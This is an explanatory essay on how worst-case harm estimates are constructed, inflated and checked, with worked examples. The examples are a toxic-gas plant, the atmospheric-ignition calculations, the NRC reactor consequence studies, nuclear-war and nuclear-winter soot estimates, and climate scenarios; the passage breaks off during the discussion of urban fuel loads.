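# How worst-case catastrophe estimates are built, what makes them too high, and how to check them

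## What a worst-case estimate is and which quantities it multiplies

A worst-case estimate is a figure for harm based on inputs that an analyst chose to give a severe outcome. Engineers make these estimates for reactor accidents and chemical leaks, health agencies for epidemics, defence analysts for nuclear war, and, more recently, researchers for harm from advanced AI. In almost all of them, the analyst supposes that something dangerous is released, traces how it reaches people, and multiplies a handful of quantities to get a number of deaths or injuries. If one input is ten times too high, so is the answer, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which input was wrong.

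The term "worst case" doesn't specify how severe the inputs should be. One analyst may use values for a bad but believable day, while another sets every input to its physical limit. The same factory can therefore have an estimate of a few hundred deaths in one document and fifty thousand in another, with no arithmetic mistake in either.

### The chain of quantities

For a hazard that spreads outward from a source, the calculation looks like this:

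harm = release × share that reaches people × people present × harm per exposure × share not prevented by mitigation

The release is the amount and kind of harmful material or effect that the scenario sets free (engineers call it the source term). A tank that holds fifty tonnes of toxic gas may leak all fifty or only two. Only some of that gas ends up in air that people breathe, because some blows across empty fields and some settles on the ground (deposition). "People present" counts the people there at that hour, and an office district has almost none at three in the morning. Harm per exposure is the chance that a given exposure kills or injures someone, where exposure means the dose a person receives, not the amount present in the area. Mitigation is anything that reduces harm after the event begins, such as going indoors, evacuation, disease control or a change of crops. The last factor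 is the share of the harm that mitigation fails to prevent, so an analyst sets it to 1 for an unmitigated case, in which nobody responds.

If any factor is zero, the harm is zero, however large the others are.

The chain fits a gas release better than an epidemic. A gas cloud thins out as it travels, but an infection multiplies in each person it reaches, so the "release" in an epidemic may be one traveller, and the number of people reached depends on what everybody does over the following weeks. The chain also covers only direct harm. Writing about asteroid impacts in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, the physicist Boslough (2019) points out that a large disaster can set off famine, disease, mass migration and war. He thinks nobody can predict or quantify those losses, but that they may still dominate the total. An estimate that leaves out such a link can be too low even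 if its inputs are inflated.

### An invented plant

Suppose 100,000 people live around a plant that stores a toxic gas, and the whole tank escapes. (Every number here is invented.) An analyst in a hurry counts all of them as exposed and assumes that the gas kills half:

100,000 × 100% × 50% = 50,000 deaths

A second analyst takes the same tank and the same town and works out where the gas goes. The wind blows in one direction at a time and the plume is narrow, so it reaches 6% of the people, or 6,000. Most of them are indoors with the windows shut. Shelter leaves 30% of the exposure, which she treats as if 1,800 people got the full dose and the rest got none. Of those still exposed, 20% die:

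100,000 × 6% × 30% × 20% = 360 deaths

The first figure is about 139 times the second. The plume accounts for a factor of roughly 17, shelter for 3.3 and lethality for 2.5, and the gap is so wide because these fairly ordinary-looking differences multiply.

The second analyst's figure of 360 is much better than 50,000, but it is still an estimate, and it relies on a shortcut. She treated a 70% cut in everyone's dose as if it spared 70% of the people. Shelter might save everyone if the gas kills only above some threshold, but hardly anyone if the dose outdoors is far above the lethal level.

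Part of the gap comes from quantities that can be measured, such as how wide a plume gets in a given wind, how fast outdoor air leaks into a closed house, and what fraction of people die at a given dose. An analyst who gets these wrong has made an error. Other parts come from choices that no measurement can settle. The analyst has to choose which wind to assume (a wind towards open country would have brought the figure close to zero), whether the whole tank is released or only what leaks before somebody closes a valve, and whether to count the protection people get from shutting their windows or deliberately show the unmitigated case. She can defend any of these choices if she states it, but a reader who sees the figure of 50,000 without the choices behind it can make little use of it.

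### What the different figures are called

The 50,000 is a bounding estimate, a figure that the true harm should not exceed, according to some stated argument. It is a valid bound only if there is reason to think that the gas can't kill more than half of the people it reaches. Otherwise the bound is 100,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) describes bounding estimates as ones that purposely overestimate exposure, so that the assessor can state that the risk is "not greater than" some value. The agency distinguishes them from high-end estimates, which concern real people at the upper end of the actual range of risk. For the plant, a high-end estimate would cover the households just downwind of the fence, while the bound treats the entire town as if it lived there.

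The inputs behind a bound are conservative, meaning that the analyst picks each value because it is more likely to overstate the harm than to understate it. Engineers are conservative in this sense when they add a margin. Scientists also use the word in nearly the opposite sense, which causes confusion. Boslough explains that a conservative scientific estimate is one that departs least from what people already expected, and that such estimates tend to understate the danger in climate research and asteroid work.

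The figure of 360 is a best estimate, which uses the most realistic value of each input. A best estimate should be reported with its uncertainty, which for the plant might be a range from 50 to 2,500.

The reasonable worst case, which the British government uses for planning, falls between the two. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Under internal guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should use a "challenging yet plausible" scenario for every risk so that they can compare risks. For the invented plant, officials might assume that the wind blows towards the town centre, so the plume reaches 15% of the people, and that the warning comes late, so 60% of those people are still exposed despite sheltering. If a quarter of those still exposed die, the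 estimate is 2,250 deaths.

An actual event can turn out worse than the reasonable worst case. In the pandemic scenario in the UK government's guide, half the population falls ill, but the guide notes that the true share could be higher or lower. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) follows the same method for health hazards and states that its scenarios do not predict the most likely course of events. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, a trade-press commentary, objects that the approach is subjective, since somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. That's true, and it is a good reason to ask for the assumptions along with the number. The method still seems worth keeping, because a planner who must order beds and vaccines needs some scenario, and the alternatives also involve judgement.

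Unlike the other estimates, expected harm includes probability. The analyst multiplies the harm from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds the results. If nine in ten full releases from the plant match the best estimate of 360 deaths and one in ten matches the reasonable worst case of 2,250, the average release kills 0.9 × 360 + 0.1 × 2,250 = 549 people. If the chance of a full release is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is about 0.55 deaths a year.

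| Figure | Inputs for the invented plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding estimate | Everybody exposed, no shelter, half die | 50,000 deaths |
| Reasonable worst case | Plume reaches 15%, shelter leaves 60%, 25% die | 2,250 deaths |
| Best estimate | Plume reaches 6%, shelter leaves 30%, 20% die | 360 deaths |
| Expected harm | Average of 549 deaths per release, 1-in-1,000 yearly chance | 0.55 deaths a year |

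### Harm if it happens, and the chance that it happens

The figures 50,000, 2,250 and 360 are all estimates of how many people would die if the tank failed. They don't include the probability that it will fail. People often overlook this, usually by quoting a conditional figure as if it were a prediction.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, scores each risk separately for likelihood and impact. Likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for malicious acts. The pandemic scenario in which half the country falls ill gets the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from the 2023 edition, define likelihood as the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario itself occurs at least once in the period. If the same definition applies in 2026, the 5–25% does not include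 the chance of a milder pandemic.

Asteroids show how far the two quantities can drift apart. An object ten kilometres across, the size of the one that ended the dinosaurs, would do about as much harm as anything can. Boslough puts the current risk from such asteroids at zero, because astronomers would already have found one that was on course to hit. (Comets from the outer solar system are another matter, though a rare one.)

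### Stopping at the bound

A deliberately high estimate is useful because it can make further analysis unnecessary. If the upper bound on harm is acceptable, the true harm is too. If the bound is unacceptable, a more careful analysis is needed, but this doesn't mean the harm is likely or even possible. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats bounding analysis as a way to deal with contributors to risk that the full probabilistic model of a reactor leaves out.

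The best-known calculation of this kind is about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might fuse neighbouring nuclei and spread the reaction around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea. In a 1982 interview quoted in the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he hadn't believed it "from the first minute". Bethe was relying on his judgement as an expert physicist. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up an argument at Los Alamos that relied much less on intuition.

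They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in that air lose energy as radiation. The reaction can sustain itself only where the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three adopted the rule of using the most dangerous value for any input in doubt.

- They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other hard enough would fuse. In the units of the field this is a target area of 2 barns, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres.
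- They credited every fusion with 17.7 million electronvolts, the highest yield among the reactions that they thought could keep a fire going.
- They left out several effects that might have kept some of the bomb's energy from feeding the reaction.

The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 10 million electronvolts (more than a hundred billion degrees), where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To start a reaction at such a temperature, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that point. According to the report's summary, much of which Inside Science reprints in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration. The release in the chain is therefore zero, so there is no need to count people or shelters.

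The real margin was wider than the safety factor of 1.6 suggests, because the three had chosen values for the doubtful inputs that made ignition more likely. A safety factor of 0.8 would have shown only that an atmosphere with unrealistically reactive nitrogen could burn. To find out whether the real atmosphere could, somebody would have needed to measure the reaction.

*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reports new, deliberately extreme calculations of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the sea. For nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, the laboratory's staff assumed a target area five times the geometric one. For the other reactions, they used values ten to a thousand times the measured ones. They assumed that the explosion released 375 megatons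 in a small fraction of a microsecond. The burning died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. For the sea, they assumed more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and a 500-megaton source produced an extra 0.006%.

Any bound covers only the routes to harm that its makers thought of. The 1946 report ends by conceding that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically, and that the argument was complicated and short of experimental support. More calculation of the same kind can't fully answer a worry about unknown routes. Part of Batzel's reply was instead that stars contain the same ingredients at high temperatures for billions of years, and that nobody has ever observed in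 them the effects that unusually reactive nitrogen would produce.

### Ranking hazards and dividing a budget

Screening means checking whether one hazard falls below a threshold. Bounds are bad for ranking hazards from worst to least bad, because they overestimate some hazards more than others.

A second invented plant stands in a narrow valley with 5,000 people. If everyone is again assumed to be exposed and half of them die, the bound is 2,500 deaths, a twentieth of the first plant's. But gas pools in the valley, so it would realistically reach 90% of the people. The old houses leave 60% of those people exposed, and 30% of the exposed die, which makes 810 deaths against the first plant's 360. If the two tanks are equally likely to fail, an official who ranks the plants by their bounds will spend the money on the first plant, where the cautious assumptions were further from the truth, even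 though a failure at the second would kill more people.

Setting a budget also requires the probability. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, told the *Guardian* in 2015 that reducing the asteroid risk would be worth $1 billion a year. Boslough gives the inputs to that figure: an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of several million dollars for each life, and a recovery that costs ten years of world output at $100 trillion a year. At $3 million a life, the loss is $3,000 trillion for the deaths plus $1,000 trillion for the recovery. If one such impact happens every 4 million years, that averages $1 billion a year. Using an upper bound of eight billion deaths instead raises the result to about $6 billion a year, and the extra money would have to come from other hazards whose losses were estimated less cautiously.

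Not everyone accepts that expected harm should settle such matters. *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004), a column on risk communication, gives the example of a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is ten deaths, the same as that of a technology that is certain to kill ten. Hardly anyone regards the two as equal, because people see the first as something that will probably kill nobody but might kill ten million. Boslough notes that if the loss of humanity counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite product, so the method can't be used to compare two such hazards or decide when to stop spending. Some people conclude that it's right to spend more than the expected value to avoid the very worst outcomes. That may be right, but they would still need a realistic probability and a realistic toll to know how much more they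 were spending.

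## Choosing the scenario and the size of the release

The release is the first factor in the chain, and analysts seldom pick it directly. They pick a story about what goes wrong, and the story settles how much gets out and when. To write one that other people can check, an analyst should:

1. name the initiating event, such as an earthquake, a burst pipe or an order to launch;
2. state what fails after that and what keeps working;
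3. set the amount released, the moment the release starts and how long it lasts;
4. justify each choice against the physical inventory (how much there is to release) and against practice (how people run the plant or plan to use the weapons).

Suppose the first invented plant has a full fifty-tonne tank. A forklift truck breaks a pipe, and gas leaks at 0.2 tonnes a minute. If an operator closes a valve after ten minutes, two tonnes escape. If the valve jams, the tank takes just over four hours to empty, and many residents can leave in that time. To assume that all fifty tonnes enter the air at once, an analyst needs a different initiating event, such as the tank splitting open, and some reason to think that this tank could split. The release can't exceed fifty tonnes in any of these scenarios, but the analyst still has to decide which one to use.

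### The release assumed in 1982

In 1982 analysts at Sandia National Laboratories produced what is now called the Siting Study. The NRC had asked them for guidance on where to build future reactors, including how many people could live nearby. According to the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (November 2012), the guidance had to apply to any reactor design. Sandia therefore skipped the first two steps for individual plants. It defined five standard releases and applied them at each of 91 sites.

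The worst of the five, siting source term 1 (SST1), combines severe core damage, the loss of every safety system and the loss of the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) after an hour and a half. It releases 45% of the core's radioactive iodine and 67% of its caesium into the outside air. SST2, the next worst, also includes severe core damage, but sprays and pools of water in the containment catch some of the radioactive material, and heavy leakage starts only after three hours.

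For a site with 50 people per square mile, SST1 led to an estimated 47 to 140 early deaths (from acute radiation injury) and 730 to 860 later deaths from cancer. Choosing SST2, the next release on the list, would remove the early deaths at typical plants and reduce the cancer deaths to between 95 and 140.

SST1 was a reasonable choice for siting rules, because a regulator who sets distances for reactors of unknown design wants a release that few reactors could exceed. But Sandia used the same release to estimate 92 early deaths at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and 45 at Surry in Virginia. These figures look like forecasts for those plants, even though Sandia used an identical release for every site.

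### Following an accident through the plant

The NRC came to regard some of its older studies as "conservative to the point that predictions were not useful" for describing real accidents. In the SOARCA project, its analysts studied the Peach Bottom and Surry nuclear plants again and tried to calculate the release instead of assuming it.

They began with existing risk assessments, which list the ways a plant can fail and estimate how often each would damage the core. They kept groups of accidents with an estimated frequency of at least one in a million per reactor-year. For accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment or the containment fails early, they lowered the threshold to one in ten million. They also kept a few rarer accidents that older studies had treated as important.

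This left mainly station blackouts, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, and some accidents that bypass the containment at Surry. The analysts chose an earthquake as the cause of the blackouts because it breaks equipment at once, whereas a fire or flood usually takes longer. SOARCA's inputs were therefore fairly severe, although the project aimed at best estimates.

The analysts then simulated each accident with MELCOR, a computer model of how heat, water, melting fuel and radioactive material move through the plant. In the fastest case at Peach Bottom, the earthquake also disables the batteries. Core damage begins after about an hour, but the release starts only after eight, when the molten core has broken through the reactor vessel and the containment. About 12% of the iodine and 2% of the caesium escape. The largest release at Surry comes from a broken pipe outside the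 containment. It starts after about 13 hours and contains 16% of the iodine and 2% of the caesium. Most of the other scenarios release between 0.5% and 2% of each.

Some of the reduction comes from simulating the whole plant. Analysts used to expect a large, early release at plants like Surry if heat burst a steam generator tube, because radioactive material could bypass the containment through the broken tube. In the simulation, the heat soon breaks a pipe inside the containment as well, and most of the radioactive material stays there. Picking the worst value for each part of the plant separately would miss this effect, because the second failure makes the first less harmful.

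Engineers once feared that molten fuel falling into water could cause a steam explosion violent enough to break both the reactor vessel and the containment. After decades of experiments, the NRC reports that this and other supposed causes of a large early release are either extremely improbable or physically infeasible.

The NRC's third reason is that SOARCA concentrated on more likely accidents. That choice of scenario does not show whether a larger release could happen. The fall from 67% of the caesium to 2% therefore reflects both better knowledge of reactors and a different selection of accidents, so not all of it is the correction of an error.

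### From 92 early deaths to none

The NRC calculated an essentially zero risk of early death at both plants, in place of the 92 and 45 early deaths. The risk was zero in every scenario except the pipe break at Surry, where it was about 1 in 100 trillion within a mile of the site boundary.

Those results depend on people evacuating. The NRC calls the scenarios "unmitigated" because the plant's staff fail to use certain emergency equipment and procedures, but the public still responds. The analysts assumed that 99.5% of the people within ten miles would evacuate, at speeds based on each plant's own evacuation estimates and reduced for rain. They also assumed that half the residents would take potassium iodide tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland, though most would not take them at the best time.

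The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, obtained a 2010 draft of the Peach Bottom results under the Freedom of Information Act. Lyman (2011) reports in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* that, in the draft, the evacuation of the ten-mile zone finishes 5 hours and 15 minutes after the warning. Most people have therefore left before a release at eight hours starts, whereas most are still in the zone when the SST1 release starts.

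Lyman, who directed nuclear power safety at UCS, objected to another assumption, that 20% of the people between ten and twenty miles away would leave without being told to. He called it optimistic and unrealistic. The NRC based the 20% on a national telephone survey, in which about a fifth of the people who had been through an evacuation order had also left on occasions when officials asked them to stay. The evidence is thin, as the agency more or less concedes. But the assumption can also make the results worse, because the extra traffic can delay people who live closer to the plant.

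The NRC attributes the near-absence of early deaths to evacuation and to smaller, later and more dispersed releases. Its comparison with the Siting Study doesn't separate these effects, so any percentage would be a guess. Two results suggest that the release accounts for most of the reduction in early deaths. SST2 already gave no early deaths in the 1982 calculations. In the burst-tube accident at Surry, the release starts after only 3.5 hours, when some residents would probably still be on the road, yet the calculation still gives no early deaths.

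Evacuation alone could hardly have done as much if the containment had failed after an hour and a half. Separating the two is also a little artificial, because people can use an evacuation plan only if the release comes late enough.

For cancer, the NRC's analysts ran a cleaner test by putting the SST1 release into their new model without changing anything else, including the timing of the evacuation. The table shows how many people per million would later die of cancer if the accident happened. The SOARCA figures are for the fast blackout at Peach Bottom and the pipe break at Surry.

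| Area around the plant | SST1 release | SOARCA release | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, within 10 miles | 3,300 | 210 | 16 |
| Peach Bottom, within 20 miles | 1,800 | 570 | 3.2 |
| Peach Bottom, within 50 miles | 460 | 190 | 2.4 |
| Surry, within 10 miles | 10,000 | 300 | 33 |
| Surry, within 20 miles | 5,100 | 340 | 15 |
| Surry, within 50 miles | 1,500 | 160 | 9 |

Close to Peach Bottom, changing the release alone cuts the cancer risk by a factor of 16. Changes to the evacuation had smaller effects in the cases the NRC tried. When the analysts extended the evacuation from ten miles to twenty, the cancer risk within ten miles of Peach Bottom roughly tripled, because the additional cars slowed the people nearest the plant. Earthquake damage to roads and bridges changed the risk by less than 10%.

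### Why the cancer risk fell so much less

The UCS objection centres on the figures for the area within fifty miles of Peach Bottom. In the 2010 draft, the fast blackout gave an average cancer risk there of 160 per million, only about three times lower than with the 1982 release. Lyman multiplied the 160 by the 5.5 million people living there and got 880 deaths. He argued that a factor of three means little when the uncertainties are so large, and that the NRC had spent more than five years confirming its old results.

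In the final report the gap at Peach Bottom is narrower still, at 2.4. Lyman's argument works less well for Surry, where the risk within fifty miles fell about ninefold. (The NRC's own summary has the difference shrinking from a factor of 33 to a factor of 2.4 with distance, but the 33 belongs to Surry and the 2.4 to Peach Bottom.)

Early deaths can fall to zero while cancer deaths fall by only about half, because the two depend on dose in different ways. Radiation causes early deaths only at high doses, which people get only near the plant. If the release is small enough, or those people have left, nobody gets a fatal dose. The cancer figures in the table are based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, so a slight exposure spread over millions of people still adds up to hundreds of deaths.

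Most of that exposure comes after the emergency. In the slower blackout at Peach Bottom, about 70% of the cancer risk within fifty miles, and 99% within ten miles, comes from people returning home and living for years on lightly contaminated land. Pennsylvania lets people return only where the dose is below 500 millirem a year, which limits the dose each of them gets, however large the release. A very large release makes more land uninhabitable, and people get no long-term dose from that land because they can't live there. A smaller release that drifts further before it settles can leave a wide area just clean enough to live in. A release with about a thirtieth of the caesium can therefore cause nearly half as much cancer risk as the larger one.

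The NRC also mentions that scientists now estimate a higher cancer risk for a given dose than they did in 1982, which may help explain why its new totals resemble the old ones. The higher risk estimate can't explain the narrow gap in the table, because the analysts changed only the release and applied the same risk factors to both columns.

With Lyman's population figure, the table implies about 2,500 cancer deaths around Peach Bottom from SST1 and a little over 1,000 from the SOARCA release. A summary should report both this drop by a factor of 2.4 and the fall in early deaths from 92 to zero. Early deaths were a small part of the toll, so their disappearance alone would make the accident seem almost harmless, while the Cancer figure alone would suggest that little had changed. The summary should also warn that the cancer total depends heavily on very small doses. If doses below the normal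 background are excluded, the NRC's cancer risks fall by a further factor of about 3 for the larger releases and 100 for the smaller ones.

The new figures are also averages over many kinds of weather. Lyman points out that the 1982 calculations gave an average of 2,800 cancer deaths within 500 miles of Peach Bottom but 37,000 in the worst weather. He expects a similar ratio for SOARCA, which could mean as many as 10,000 deaths within 50 miles. An average is the right best estimate, but planners who want a worst case also need the bad-weather figure.

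### The accidents that SOARCA left out

Lyman's strongest complaint, it seems to me, was that SOARCA never analysed the kind of accident behind SST1, a large pipe break with early containment failure.

The NRC left out large pipe breaks inside the containment because they are rare, with an estimated frequency at Peach Bottom of one or two per billion reactor-years. Rarity is a sound reason to leave them out of a study of likely accidents, but it doesn't limit how bad an accident could be.

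A harder case is an earthquake strong enough to break the cooling system and the containment directly and disable the safety systems at the same moment. Of all the omitted accidents, this one looks most like SST1. The NRC excluded it because engineers can't yet confidently estimate the size of the hole in the containment. It added that a fair assessment would also have to count the harm such an earthquake would do with no reactor nearby. Both points are true, but an analyst can give a range for an uncertain leak rather than leave the event out, which has the same effect on the total as entering zero.

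The project also excluded accidents at several reactors at once, accidents during shutdown, fires and leaks in spent-fuel pools, and deliberate attacks. In March 2011, with the study almost finished, a station blackout led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The NRC's analysts had modelled a station blackout at a plant of similar design, but only for one reactor at a time. The NRC thinks that counting several reactors would not much change its finding that the risk to each individual is low, but accepts that only an explicit analysis could confirm this.

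SOARCA's estimate of essentially zero early deaths therefore applies only to the selected accidents, not to every possible reactor accident. NRC's *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences* (2020) describes how the agency later extended the work with a study of a third plant, Sequoyah, and uncertainty analyses for all three.

### How many warheads a nuclear war would use

In a nuclear war, the release depends first on how many warheads explode and where. The next step of the estimate covers how much smoke the fires produce and how high it rises. A nuclear war starts with a human decision, so a simulation of equipment such as pipes and pumps can't supply the number of warheads.

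In its defence act for 2021, the US Congress asked for a review of the science, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report describes scenarios for a war and reviews what scientists know about fires, smoke, climate, crops and economies, but it does not connect any scenario to an outcome, so it is not a source for a death toll. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not assess radioactive fallout. A death toll based only on the effects the report covers would be too low, because it would omit deaths from blast and fallout.

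The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios as starting points for later modelling:

- 2,000 warheads in a large exchange between major nuclear powers;
- 400 in a moderate one;
- 150 in a war between regional powers;
- a single detonation.

The committee warned that the real number in each case could be considerably lower or higher, depending on what each side chose to do.

It also found that earlier studies had set the number too high in two ways. Many modelled tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, while earlier National Academies studies and military strategies suggest that about 50% is more likely. The outdated stockpiles matter more, because going from 20,000 warheads to 2,000 reduces the number by a factor of ten, while assuming half the arsenal is used reduces it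 by a factor of two.

An analyst who writes "half the arsenal" needs to specify which arsenal. The New START treaty, whose extension ran to 4 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, or 3,100 together. Half of that total is 1,550, while the committee's largest scenario, at 2,000 warheads, would use about 65% of it. The limit excluded reserve warheads and shorter-range weapons, so 2,000 would be a smaller share of the two countries' full arsenals.

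The 50% figure is a judgement about how governments would behave in a kind of war that nobody has fought. It is a better central value than 100%, but it is not an upper limit. For a bounding estimate, the right input is the whole current stockpile, provided the analyst says so. The National Academies committee recommended that military experts supply credible estimates of the share, and that future scenarios include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, because a warhead that explodes over a missile field ignites much less material than one that explodes over a city.

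### A climate scenario that became outdated

Climate researchers use standard greenhouse gas pathways so that they can compare results. The highest in one widely used set is RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising through the century with little effort to limit them. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers have often used RCP8.5 as a baseline, the future to expect if governments adopt no new policies. If that baseline is too high, a study will overstate both the damage from climate change and the benefit of any policy measured against the baseline.

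The pathways changed in 2026. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast substitute for full climate models, lists the seven new ones, from "high" to "low-negative". It describes RCP8.5, its successor SSP5-8.5 and the somewhat lower SSP3-7.0 as "rather implausible" under current policies, unless governments reverse those policies against strong economic forces that favour renewable energy. *GCMagicc v1* applies the new pathways but did not set them, so it is second-hand evidence for why the old upper end was dropped.

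RCP8.5 is still useful as a stress test. *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026), which is about sinking ground, pairs it with the intermediate RCP4.5 and labels the two conditions "moderate and extreme". "Extreme" is a fair label, but the same passage treats the range between the two as plausible, which is hard to reconcile with the newer assessment. An insurer can sensibly check whether its reserves would be sufficient under RCP8.5, but it would probably charge too much if it set premiums as though RCP8.5 were the expected future.

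## Estimating how far material travels and how long it stays in the air

After setting the size of the release, the analyst estimates what share of it reaches people. For airborne material, that share depends on how high the material rises and how soon it comes down.

Smoke from burning cities does its global harm by blocking sunlight, so it does more harm the longer it stays in the air. Radioactive debris decays while it is aloft, so a longer stay makes it less dangerous. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) report in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* that about 100 small nuclear tests in Nevada exposed the US population to roughly as much external radiation as the worldwide fallout from 400 megatons of large tests. The large explosions had thrown their debris into the stratosphere, where much of the radioactivity died away before it reached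 the ground. Assuming that all material rises as high as possible therefore gives a worst case for smoke but can understate the danger from fallout.

### How particles leave the air

In dry deposition, particles drift into the ground, leaves, walls or water and stick. Modellers usually estimate the deposition rate by multiplying the concentration near the ground by a "deposition velocity", which depends on the kind of particle and the surface below it. Suppose, for illustration, that the velocity is a millimetre per second and the particles are mixed evenly through the lowest kilometre of air. The layer then clears on a timescale of 1,000 metres divided by 0.001 metres per second, or about twelve days.

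Rain often removes particles from the air much faster than they would settle on their own. Cloud droplets form on particles or collect them, and if the droplets grow into rain, the particles come down too. Falling rain also sweeps up particles below the cloud. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) uses a climate model in which removal inside a cloud depends on how quickly the cloud makes rain, and removal below it depends on how hard the rain falls. Rain is also patchy. After the Chernobyl accident, it created radioactive hot spots a few hundred kilometres from the reactor. An analyst who spreads deposition evenly over a region will therefore get the worst-hit places wrong.

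Rain can remove less of the smoke when it is fresh and thick, because so many particles share the water in a cloud that the droplets stay too small to fall. Toon and colleagues support this by comparing smoke with carbon monoxide, a gas from the same fires that rain hardly removes. Near forest fires, the ratio of smoke particles to carbon monoxide is between 5 and 20 in their units. It was still about 7 in Canadian smoke that had reached the stratosphere over Florida, but about 1 in old smoke that had passed through tropical storms. Rain had apparently removed little of the Canadian smoke and most of the tropical smoke, so smoke that rises quickly is much more likely to escape removal by rain.

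The stratosphere lies above the troposphere, the layer where most weather occurs. In the troposphere, air gets colder with height, and warm air can keep rising until it forms clouds and rain. In the stratosphere, the temperature increases with height, so air pushed upwards soon becomes colder and heavier than its surroundings and sinks back. As a result, there is little vertical mixing and almost no rain. Particles leave mainly with a slow global circulation that takes about three years to turn over, according to the National Academies.

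The height at which the stratosphere begins varies. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) puts it at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but 16 to 19 over India and Pakistan. Smoke that rises to 12 kilometres would therefore be in the stratosphere over Hamburg but several kilometres below it over India or Pakistan. Smoke that only just reaches the stratosphere can still be removed within months, because outside the tropics, air in the lowest part of the stratosphere can move sideways into the tropical troposphere. Smoke above about 18 kilometres stays much longer.

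Researchers measure how long material stays in the air by its e-folding time, the time in which its mass falls to about 37% of the starting value. If the e-folding time is τ, the share left after a time t is e^(−t/τ). In the simulations by Cheung and colleagues, the e-folding time is three months for soot below about 15 kilometres and more than three years for soot above that height. After a year, about 2% of the low soot would remain, compared with roughly three quarters of the high soot. Whether soot rises the last few kilometres can therefore matter more than whether the amount of smoke doubles.

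### Calculating the soot from burning cities

Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if fires in bombed cities put enough soot into the stratosphere to dim the sun around the world. The soot calculation is a chain of its own:

soot reaching the stratosphere = number of fires × burned area × fuel per area × share burned × soot per unit of fuel × share lofted

- The number of fires counts the warheads that set a city alight.
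- The burned area is the area of each fire, in square kilometres.
- The fuel per area, or fuel load, is the mass of everything that could burn, in grams per square centimetre. One gram per square centimetre is 10,000 tonnes per square kilometre.
- The share burned is the fraction of that fuel which the fire consumes.
- The soot per unit of fuel is in grams of soot per gram of fuel burned. Soot here means black carbon, the part of smoke that absorbs sunlight.
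- The share lofted is the fraction of the soot that reaches the stratosphere, after rain has taken its part.

Toon and colleagues applied most of this chain to a war in which India and Pakistan each suffer 50 explosions of 15 kilotons, the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They assumed that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. They had hardly any surveys of fuel loads in the region's cities, so they multiplied the local population by 11 tonnes of fuel per person, an average for the developed world in about 1980. This gave fuel loads of 35 grams per square centimetre for the Indian targets and 28 for the Pakistani ones.

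For India, 50 fires × 13 square kilometres × 350,000 tonnes per square kilometre comes to about 228 million tonnes of fuel. They assumed that all of it burns, that about 2% of the mass becomes soot and that rain from the fire's own clouds removes a fifth of the soot. That leaves 3.67 million tonnes. Pakistan adds 2.9 million, for a total of about 6.6 million. (Researchers write these amounts in teragrams, and one teragram is a million tonnes.)

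Some of these inputs are generous. Toon and colleagues describe their assumptions that all the fuel burns and that rain removes little of the soot as upper limits. From data on car ownership, rubbish, carbon dioxide emissions and consumption of plant products, they also concluded that people in developing countries might have a third to a half as much fuel each, but they didn't apply that reduction to the totals above. (Hess describes their figures as already halved, but the totals match the inputs only without the halving.) Halving the fuel would give 3.3 million tonnes of soot.

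The contents of buildings offer another check. A survey of Indian offices found 1.9 grams of fuel per square centimetre on each floor. Reaching 35 grams would require stacking the contents of eighteen office floors over the whole target, including the streets. The comparison isn't exact, because the 35 also has to cover timber, petrol, plastics and roofing, but it suggests that 35 is on the high side. With a third to a half of the fuel, the Indian and Pakistani targets would have between 9 and 18 grams per square centimetre.

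Other evidence suggests higher fuel loads. Estimates for the parts of Hamburg that burned in 1943 range from 12 to 47 grams per square centimetre. The population method gives 12 for the densest American targets, while an older study gave 23 to 63 for the inner cores of typical American cities.

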